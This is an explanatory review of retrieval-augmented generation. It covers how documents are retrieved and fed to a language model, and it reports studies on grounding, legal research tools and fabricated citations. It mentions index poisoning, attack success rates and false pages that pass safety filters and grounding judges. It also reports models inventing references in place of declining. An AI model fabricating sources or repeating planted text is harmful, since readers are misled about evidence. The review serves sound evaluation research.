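# Retrieval and source provenance: do they make language-model answers better grounded and less harmful?

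## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what would make its answers grounded and safe?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Before the model answers, the system finds relevant documents and gives them to it. Without this step, the model relies only on what it learned in training, which is stored in its numerical weights. That information stops at the date of training, leaves out private archives and gives readers no sources to check. Retrieval lets an operator update the system by changing the documents, and it lets answers include citations. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lists medical question answering, legal drafting, educational chatbots and summarising financial reports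 among the method's uses. Many people also expect RAG to make answers safer, especially when someone has vetted the documents first.

### From question to cited answer

Patients often ask pharmacists whether they can take a certain blood-pressure tablet with a certain painkiller. Suppose the correct answer is no, and a patient asks a health website that runs a RAG system instead.

Before anyone asks a question, software collects leaflets, hospital pages and articles and splits them into passages, each about a paragraph long. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and stores the vectors and passages in a searchable collection called an index. Splitting can separate related information. If a leaflet names a painkiller in one paragraph and gives the warning in the next, a search may return the first without the second.

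When the question arrives, a component called the retriever scores the passages against it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this step as

R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) },  i = 1, …, N

Here q is the question and D is the index, which holds N documents D₁, D₂ and so on (passages, once the software has split them). The encoder E turns a text into a vector, and σ measures the similarity of two vectors, for example by the cosine of the angle between them or by their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Top-k selects the k passages most similar to the question, and R(q, D) is the set of those passages. Some retrievers use no encoder and instead count the words that a passage shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. The standard formula of this kind is BM25, which An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are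 Not Safer*, use to search Wikipedia.

Many systems then add re-ranking, a second scoring step that decides which passages the model receives and in what order. The retriever might return fifty passages and the re-ranker might keep five. Because the re-ranker scores so few passages, it can use a slower and more thorough method. It can also compare the passages with one another, which a retriever searching millions of them cannot do.

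The second formula covers the answer itself:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

The generator F is the language model. It receives the question q, the retrieved passages R(q, D) and an instruction P, and produces the answer y. An and colleagues distinguish two common forms of P. One restricts the model to the documents, and the other also lets it use its own knowledge. On the health website, P might be an instruction to answer only from the five numbered passages and to put the number of the supporting passage after every sentence.

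Neither formula has a term for whether a passage is true, who issued it or whether it could help someone do harm. The function σ measures only how close a passage is to the question. A supplement seller's page whose heading repeats the patient's question almost word for word can easily outscore the regulator's leaflet, which answers it in the plain wording of a table of interactions. The basic method therefore needs additions to account for reliability and safety.

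### From a Wikipedia index to deep research agents

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a text generator with 400 million parameters to an index of Wikipedia. They objected that models that keep everything in their weights are hard to revise, give little insight into their predictions and produce "hallucinations", fluent statements with no basis in fact. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and fetched five or ten per question during training.

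Lewis and colleagues combined passages differently from what is now common. In one version, the generator computed the probability of an answer separately for each passage, and the system summed these probabilities, weighting each by the probability the retriever gave that passage. They also trained the question encoder and the generator jointly, without labelling the right passage. Developers today often skip this training and insert the retrieved text into the prompt, which is why almost any language model can serve as F.

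The index has remained ordinary text through every redesign, which Lewis and colleagues describe as both "human-readable" and "human-writable". People can inspect the text the model was given, and an operator can correct the system by editing a document. But anyone else who can get a document into the index may also be able to change the answers. An index that contains documents placed there for that purpose is called poisoned.

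Lewis and colleagues also counted provenance among the field's open problems, by which they meant the ability to trace an output back to the evidence behind it. Someone deciding whether to trust that evidence needs provenance in a stricter sense, which is a record of where a document came from, who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. A citation takes the patient from the answer to a page, but the patient needs the page's provenance to know whether a medicines regulator or a supplement seller wrote it.

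Later systems replaced the curated index with the web. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of such systems, lists Bing Copilot, Perplexity AI, YouChat and ChatGPT as products that advertise live retrieval with citations. Their index is effectively whatever a search engine returns, and the operator has vetted almost none of it.

Deep research agents search many times, read many pages and write a long report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, describes a shared loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising, and lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the systems that support this kind of work. According to *AgentIR* (2026), a paper on retrieval for such agents, they often run more than 20 rounds of retrieval on one task. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues, contrasts standard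 RAG, which follows a fixed workflow, with deep research agents, which plan their own steps, keep a working memory and correct their course.

Given the question about the two medicines, an agent might first look up how the body breaks down each drug, find the name of an enzyme, search for that enzyme, and then look for case reports. Each search depends on what the agent has already read, so a page with false information that it reads early can affect which sources it chooses later as well as how it words the report.

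### Grounded, true, cited, safe, resistant

Suppose the supplement seller's page states that the two medicines are harmless together. The retriever ranks it first, and the model tells the patient that the combination is fine and cites the page. The model has followed P exactly. Every claim in the answer comes from a retrieved passage, and the citation leads to a real page that makes the same claim, but the advice is dangerous.

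An answer is grounded when the supplied passages support all its claims. The usual definitions, by design, do not require those passages to be true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement as attributable to a source if an ordinary hearer would accept "According to [the source], [the statement]". They avoid absolute judgements of fact and leave the quality of the source to separate measures. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, likewise define groundedness as strict support by the context.

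*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, by Jacovi, Wang and colleagues at Google (2025), applies the idea most strictly. In its benchmark, a response fails if even one informative claim lacks support in the document, and the model may not bring in outside knowledge even where it conflicts with the document. A model that had learned in training that the two medicines are dangerous together, and contradicted the seller's page on that basis, would fail. The rule makes sense for measuring grounding alone, but it would be an odd rule for a pharmacist to follow. Because a vague reply is easy to ground, the benchmark also disqualifies responses that do not properly address the request.

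Truth, meaning agreement with the world, has to be tested separately from grounding. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a later suite by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), scores grounding in a supplied document separately from recall of facts and from answering with a search tool. A correct answer can also be ungrounded. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, notes that a test of correctness alone cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right. A model that was right by luck may get the next question wrong. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, counts "correct but unsupported" answers as failures.

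Citation support is narrower than grounding because it concerns only whether the source cited for a claim backs that claim. An answer can be grounded in one retrieved passage but cite another that doesn't support it, so a reader who checks the citation won't find the evidence. A citation is unsupported if the source exists but does not back the claim, and fabricated if the source never existed.

An answer is unsafe if it gives harmful help or content that the model's safety rules say it should not give. Researchers use different lists of such harms. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) covers violent, sexual and nonviolent crime, hate, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. It leaves out specialised advice, including medical advice, because the category is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context. The false reassurance about the two medicines therefore counts as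 safe under that list. An and colleagues use 16 risk categories based on OpenAI's policy, which include some professional advice, such as tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law. A rate of "unsafe" answers therefore means little unless the reader knows which list was used.

The table takes the same two medicines through several possible answers, with "safe" in the narrow sense of withholding harmful help.

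| Answer | Grounded | True | Citation supports claim | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", from the seller's page, citing it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes", from the seller's page, citing a page on dosage | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "No", from the model's training, citing the page on dosage | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "No", citing the regulator's leaflet, plus a correct waiting period that no passage mentions | No | Yes | Yes, for the cited claim | Yes |
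| A correct, cited account of the interaction, given to someone who has said they want to poison a relative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A refusal | No claims to ground | No claims to test | No citation | Yes |

A good source does not guarantee a safe answer. The regulator's leaflet is accurate, official and written to protect patients, but it gives the would-be poisoner information that could be used to harm someone.

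Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that is unwilling to help from one that cannot find the answer in its documents. If the system tells the poisoner only that its passages do not cover the matter, a simple count of refusals would include this as a success, although the same model might help if it retrieved the right passage. To judge whether an answer is harmful, researchers commonly use safety classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

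Resistance to attack is a property of the whole system rather than of any single answer. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. The patient can get bad advice without an attack, since the seller may have written the false page in good faith. A system that keeps every planted page out of its index can still be wrong if it repeats an outdated warning from a genuine leaflet. A model that ignored its retrieved passages would be very hard to attack through them, but it would lose the benefits of retrieval.

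### Where a check can go

*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists several problems with retrieved documents: they can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete, adversarial or badly ranked. Tran and colleagues sort defences against attacks by stage: retrieval, re-ranking, generation and traceback, which means finding the document responsible for a bad answer. For the wider question of grounding and safety, it helps to consider checks at five points: when a document enters the index, at retrieval, at re-ranking, before generation and after generation (including traceback).

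When adding a document to the index, the operator can verify who issued it, whether anyone has altered it and whether it contains dangerous instructions. The operator does this check only once per document and can take time over it. However, the check happens before a user asks a question, so the operator cannot know whether a leaflet on drug interactions will help a patient or someone planning a poisoning. Operators of systems that search the open web mostly cannot make this check, because someone else built the index.

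At retrieval, the operator can add a term for the source's authority or date to the score σ, so that the regulator's leaflet starts with an advantage over the seller's page.

At re-ranking, the system has a short list of passages and can check whether they disagree. If four passages warn against the combination and one recommends it, comparing them reveals a conflict that no single passage would show. This check depends on the majority being right.

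A safety filter is a classifier or rule that removes or demotes harmful passages before the model reads them. It often runs just before generation, the last chance to keep text away from the model, though an operator can also run one when documents are first added. The filter would pass the seller's page, because a polite, false sentence about two common medicines contains nothing that a harm classifier is built to detect.

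After the model generates an answer, one program can compare each claim with the retrieved passages, another can test whether each citation supports its sentence, and a safety classifier can check the answer for harmful content. Only the classifier is relevant to the poisoner. None of the three would stop the false reassurance to the patient, because that answer matches its source.

### The hypothesis

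Much of this work is based on the expectation that good sources plus filtering give grounded and harmless answers. On safety, An and colleagues hypothesize that if the documents contain no statements that violate safety rules, a model that answers from them should be safer than the same model without them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser call a similar view the conventional wisdom, in which poisoned documents are the main remaining risk.

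The reasoning is plausible, but it depends on two assumptions that experiments can test. The first is that the model takes its answer from the passages, so that better passages produce better answers. The second is that harmless passages cannot lead to a harmful answer. For that to hold, the model must add nothing dangerous from its own training, must not put harmless facts to harmful use, and must refuse the same requests whether it is given five documents or none.

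## Does retrieval make answers more accurate and more faithful to the sources?

To test whether better passages produce better answers, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without documents and compare the scores. The gains are large when the model is given a passage that contains the answer, and smaller when a system has to find that passage among similar ones.

### The same questions with and without documents

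Before testing harmful requests, Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave 1,000 harmless factual questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered first with no documents and then with a passage containing the answer (the oracle condition). In a mixed condition, the model also received distractors, which are passages that resemble the question but don't answer it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

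| Model | No documents | Answering passage | Mixed with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6 | 91.9 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3 | 90.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 87.8 | 20.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2 | 84.4 | 28.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.1 |

The score without documents measures what a model remembers from training. The oracle score measures whether it can find an answer in a passage, and in the mixed condition it must also choose among passages. No retriever was used, so a failed search could not lower any of these scores.

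The jump from under 10% to over 80% is partly due to how the questions were chosen. They come from *MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from existing sets of questions about Wikipedia. Park and colleagues removed every question that Llama-3.1-8B could answer without the passage, then kept only those it answered correctly with the passage. This selection pushes the score without documents towards zero and the oracle score towards 100%, especially for Llama-3.1-8B.

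A source passage improves accuracy less for models that already answer more questions correctly from memory. In Park and colleagues' tests on all 7,560 questions, GPT-4o answered 45.8% correctly from memory and 91.1% when given the passage containing the answer. Llama-2-7B, a small and much weaker model, rose from 6.6% to 83.0%, about eight points below GPT-4o.

Live web search also helps. Cheng and colleagues collected 1,884 hard questions for models that use a search engine and removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching. With the search tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 60.0% of the remaining questions correctly.

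The two benchmark studies disagree sharply about how much distractors reduce accuracy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that accuracy fell by more than half for every model. Park and colleagues gave five models a fixed set of five passages per question, at least one of which contained the answer, and still measured accuracy of 74% to 87%. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference, since Qwen2-7B reached 83.7% in Park and colleagues' study, while its successor, Qwen-2.5-7B, reached only 24.1% in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's later one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe their mixed sets as retaining "a capped amount of answer-bearing evidence", so many of the sets may have contained less of the answer, but they do not explain the low scores. Distractors clearly reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

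### When the search fails

A working system has to find the right passage before it can use it. Park and colleagues connected their models to retrievers that searched a pool of 37,800 passages. They marked each question 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise under three conditions: with no documents (b), with only the passage containing the answer (o), and with the retrieved passages (m). Each question falls into one of four outcomes based on these marks. The outcomes shown here are for systems that retrieve five passages.

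| Outcome | Marks | GPT-4o with Contriever | GPT-4o with NV-Embed-v2 | Llama-2-7B with NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the answering passage and with retrieved passages | o = 1, m = 1 | 68.5% | 80.5% | 63.0% |
| Right with the answering passage, wrong with retrieved passages | o = 1, m = 0 | 22.7% | 10.6% | 19.9% |
| Wrong from memory and with the answering passage | b = 0, o = 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 16.4% |
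| Right from memory, wrong with the answering passage | b = 1, o = 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Contriever's first five results included 71% of the passages that contained answers, compared with 96% for NV-Embed-v2. Switching from Contriever to NV-Embed-v2 halved the share of questions that GPT-4o could have answered but didn't. The remaining failures probably come mostly from distraction, because NV-Embed-v2 rarely missed the passage that contained the answer.

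Retrieving more text does not reliably improve answers. When NV-Embed-v2 returned five passages instead of three, Llama-2-7B's share of questions in the top row fell from 66.2% to 63.0%, and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Additional passages bring in more answers but also more distractors, and a weaker model has more trouble telling them apart.

Real indexes are also larger and messier than this pool, and real users make typing errors. TAIRC's *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, a review of research on RAG, describes more than 1,000 experiments by Perçin and colleagues (2025) in which minor changes to a question's wording altered performance. It also describes work by Trappolini and colleagues (2026) on grading retrievers. Traditional measures were designed for human readers, who can skip irrelevant results. Across five datasets and six models, a measure that penalised distracting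 passages correlated up to 36% more strongly with the accuracy of the final answers than traditional measures did.

### When the model misreads or overrides the passage

Better search does not improve the bottom two rows of the table. GPT-4o answered 8.3% of the questions wrong both from memory and when given the passage containing the answer, and Llama-2-7B did so for 16.4%. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the model was asked for the largest age group in a place called Cunter. The passage gives 14.6% for people aged 20 to 29 and 18.2% for those aged 40 to 49, but the model chose the younger group, which the passage lists first.

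The position of the relevant text affects answers in longer inputs too. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), which TAIRC summarises, Liu and colleagues varied this position and found that models often did best when the text was near the beginning or end and substantially worse when it was in the middle. A system can therefore retrieve the right page and list it among its sources, but still not use it in the answer.

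A passage can also conflict with what the model remembers. In Park and colleagues' tests, one model was asked what the Australian resort of Torquay would be called if it had kept its original name, and it correctly answered "Spring Creek" from memory. It changed its answer to Puebla after receiving a passage that gives Spring Creek as the original name and adds that an 1882 directory used the name Puebla. Such reversals were rare, affecting about one in eighty of the questions that GPT-4o could answer unaided. But nearly all the passages that answered the questions were accurate, so the figure doesn't show how often a false passage would displace a correct memory.

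The opposite conflict, in which a model's outdated memory overrides a correct passage, is a particular danger in law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research products, gives a likely example. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts apply the "undue burden" standard to state regulation of abortion. The US Supreme Court abandoned that standard in 2022. All three articles the product cited discuss the reversal, one of them in its title. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training data over the retrieved text when far more of that data supports the familiar rule. They could not confirm the cause of any single error because the products are closed.

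### When the passages are not enough

Sometimes the index does not hold the answer, or the retriever returns only part of it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated these cases from the rest. They defined a question as having sufficient context if and only if the retrieved passages make some answer plausible, whether or not that answer is true. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label cases at scale, after checking that its labels were right for 93% of 115 cases that people had labelled.

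Insufficient passages were common even in standard tests. In Musique, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the passages supplied with the dataset were insufficient in 55.4% of cases. Models also failed on some questions with sufficient passages, usually by giving a wrong answer instead of declining.

Adding documents also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of that fall is welcome, because a model that has found the answer should give it, but models also became more likely to answer when the passages did not settle the question. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text, even if it is insufficient, may raise a model's confidence.

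Between 35% and 62% of the answers given on insufficient passages were still correct, depending on the model and dataset. Some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap from memory. For example, one question was which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages list actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the role itself, and even a correct answer is not grounded in the passages.

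A system that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would lose the correct answers that models still give in those cases. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and the system declined when the combined score was low. The proportion of correct answers among those given rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Training models on examples whose correct response was "I don't know" worked less well, because the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

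These models were from 2024. Later ones do better, but the problem remains. In Cheng and colleagues' web-search test of December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of questions correctly and declined to answer 4.4%, which leaves about 12% wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus answered only 73.2% correctly but declined 16.9%, so it was wrong slightly less often, at about 10%. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and a pharmacist would probably choose Claude. By March 2026 the best score on the test had risen to 85.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

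### A test of professional tools

Companies that sell RAG to professionals have made strong claims for it. In 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of the company's products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues tested that product along with Ask Practical Law AI and a competitor, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and compared all three with GPT-4 without documents.

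The researchers put 202 legal questions to each system and registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not choose them based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, re-scored 48 responses and agreed on 85.4% of them.

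In the study, a response counts as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, and Westlaw on one in three. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw to about 42%, and Ask Practical Law AI to 19%.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, which summarizes an early version of the study, calls this "a substantial improvement". But the two Thomson Reuters products achieved it partly by answering less often. Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer or gave no supporting source for 62% of the questions. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct responses, neither product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did better than both products on this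 measure.

The products display the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could often work out what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated responses but only 20% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for instance, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similarly named but unrelated concept. Westlaw's main problem was reasoning, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinated responses, often after it had retrieved relevant material. It cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

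Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which had tested only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) printed the company's statement that this tool was not meant for research into primary law and that Westlaw's was "the right tool for this work". The company also wanted researchers to set benchmarks and definitions with the industry. According to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, many others considered the comparison "apples to oranges". The complaint about the choice of product was fair, and the researchers added Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in a version released on May 30, 2024. The Westlaw tool was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often.

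A stronger reservation is that Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose. They say their rates do not estimate how often the products fail in everyday use. The rates also describe the products as they were between March and May 2024, and Lexis+ AI was already changing during the test. Even so, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) was still recommending the study to lawyers in April 2026.

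### How researchers score faithfulness

Hand-grading is too slow for routine comparisons of models, so researchers use other language models as judges. The best-known benchmark that does this is FACTS Grounding, in which a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains 1,719 examples, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether a response is grounded and whether it properly addresses the request. A model's score is the share of its responses that pass both tests, averaged over the two judges.

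Google DeepMind (2024) said it used several judges to guard against a model favouring responses from its own family, but this does not make the judges accurate. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people had accepted 252 and rejected 68. Their published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 bad responses and wrongly rejected 42 of the good ones. GPT-5 was stricter, catching 46 and wrongly rejecting 69. A judge that accepted every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either model, but would have caught no bad responses. Both judges rejected more responses than people did, so the benchmark probably understates how faithful models are, and small differences between scores mean little.

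The choice of judges also changes the results. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently from the benchmark's first version. The second version uses the same prompts but new judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% on it.

Cheng and colleagues published scores for 15 models in December 2025, so none of the models of late 2026 are included. The table compares some of the grounding scores with the same models' scores for recalling facts without documents and for answering with web search.

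| Model | Grounding | Recall | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Newer models were not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro was far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recall and search but scored five points lower on grounding, where GPT-5.1 also scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 was among the better models at recall and search but among the worst at keeping to a document. An operator who needs faithful answers therefore can't assume that a generally capable model will give them, or that an upgrade will preserve them.

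Even a perfect grounding score would not mean the documents are true. The judges check a response only against the document supplied, so a model that repeated the supplement seller's false claim would pass.

Honest and authoritative documents can cause the same problem. In another of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Lexis+ AI wrongly gave the undue-burden standard as current law, but this time its answer was based on the text it cited. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, and relied on that opinion's description of the earlier case that set the standard. The Supreme Court has since overruled that earlier case. A grading model given only *Reynolds* and the answer would have had little reason to fail the answer.

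## How often do models cite sources that do not exist?

A lawyer can check Lexis+ AI's mistake about the undue-burden standard by reading *Reynolds*, which is a real case, but a fabricated citation leaves the reader no source to check. In tests from 2026, even the better models invented roughly one reference in ten when they wrote from memory, though the rate varied widely between tests. Web search lowers the rate to a few percent or less for most systems, but by one count 13% of a deep research agent's links led to pages that probably never existed.

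### How a model writes a reference to nothing

A language model generates text in small pieces, choosing each one according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. This process does not include looking up references. References are easy to imitate because they have a fixed pattern of names, title, journal, year and identifier. If thousands of training documents cite a paper in the same way, the most likely continuation is usually the correct one. If only a few do, the model may fill in plausible details, such as a surname common in the field, a title that suits the question and the name of a real journal.

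The errors researchers find fit this account. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Even when a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the author list was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the rest. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

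Invented references also change from one attempt to the next. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave a model each request three times. References that appeared in only one answer matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Models seem to reproduce well-memorized papers consistently but fill gaps differently on each attempt.

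Models could decline instead of guessing, but most rarely do. Of the 26 models Topaz and colleagues tested, 24 declined fewer than 3% of requests. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined 14.9%. Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026), argue that common training and evaluation methods encourage guessing over admitting uncertainty.

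Web search helps because it puts the correct addresses in the text the model reads, so the model can copy one instead of recalling it. But a model that still writes the address piece by piece can garble a long one, blend two together or produce one from memory. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, point out that retrieval from a known collection can rule out invented addresses by design, while commercial products may still generate them from memory. The health website described earlier would avoid the problem if the model wrote only a passage number and ordinary software inserted the stored address. The software could also reject any number that matched no passage.

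### References written from memory

Naser's audit covers 69,557 references that ten models produced without retrieval, on topics in four academic fields. Software compared each reference with three scholarly databases and scored it out of 100, weighting the title at 60% and the authors and year at 20% each. Naser counted every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated. By this rule, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

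These headline rates overstate how much the models invented. More than half of the references that failed (58.3%) scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, 71 turned out to be real papers, mostly cited inexactly. Counting all references with these scores as real lowers the models' rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the share across all ten models from 42% to 17%. It also shrinks GPT-5-mini's lead over the older GPT-4o-mini from 34 percentage points to about 7. Claude Haiku 4.5 still does slightly worse than its predecessor, so a newer model is not always safer to ask for references.

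Under the strict rule, the models did best on artificial intelligence and language processing (26.6% hallucinated) and worst on structural engineering (50.1%), whose literature is less freely available online. All ten did worse when Naser asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones. Both patterns fit the explanation that models invent more references where they have less training data. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

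Topaz and colleagues set a harder task by asking for one particular reference instead of letting the models choose papers they knew well. The models fabricated 55.4% of their responses overall, but that includes very small models such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98.4%. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2% of all responses, largely because it declined so often, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, and got every detail right in 48.1%.

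The same model did better when it could choose which papers to cite. Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 published papers, again without retrieval, at both low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. The share of references that they could not match to any record fell from 12.4% at low effort to 6.8% at high effort. Some of the unmatched references may be real works missing from the databases. Because the model could not look anything up, the improvement must come from better use of its memory, perhaps by dropping doubtful references or choosing better-known papers. In summaries of its reasoning, the model mentioned caution and checking more often at high effort. Within each setting, however, lists with more cautious summaries were not more accurate, so readers can't use the summaries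 to judge which lists to trust.

### Links from systems that search the web

Rao and colleagues measured web addresses instead of scholarly references. They requested each page and sorted the links into three groups. A live link opens. A stale link no longer works, but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, holds a copy that shows the page once existed. If a link does not work and the archive has no copy from any date, they call it hallucinated. Thus

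hallucinated links = non-working links − stale links

They applied this to answers that other researchers had collected for 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The paper gives the dataset's size as 53,090 links, but the ten systems it analyses account for only 23,269 of them. The table shows the results for those ten as percentages of each system's links.

| System | Links | Non-working | Stale | Hallucinated |
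|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
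| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 13.3 |

The two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their pooled links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many rounds of retrieval and writing. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than the average model with ordinary search. The agents' higher pooled rate therefore reflects a serious problem with Google's agent and is little evidence about agents in general. Google's agent gave about 113 links per report, so around 15 would have led to pages with no sign of ever having existed, compared with between one and two per report for OpenAI's agent.

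Other research agents invent almost no references. *BizSage* (2026), which introduces a research agent of the same name, reports no invented references among the 894 its agent produced, compared with five for one competing agent and two for another. The agent's developers ran this test themselves.

None of the four GPT models in the table produced stale links. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that these models were writing addresses without taking them from search results. That may be right, but addresses remembered from training should include some real pages that have since disappeared, so the absence of stale links is still puzzling.

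Their second dataset is larger, with 168,021 links that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved for expert questions in 32 fields. Of these links, 8.2% did not work, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The paper does not separate these failures into stale and hallucinated links, and the researchers took the links from the search tools' results, not from the written answers. The figures therefore mostly measure how many search results are dead, and the finding that 3–13% of links are hallucinated rests on the first dataset and its older models.

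### Whether these rates are lower bounds

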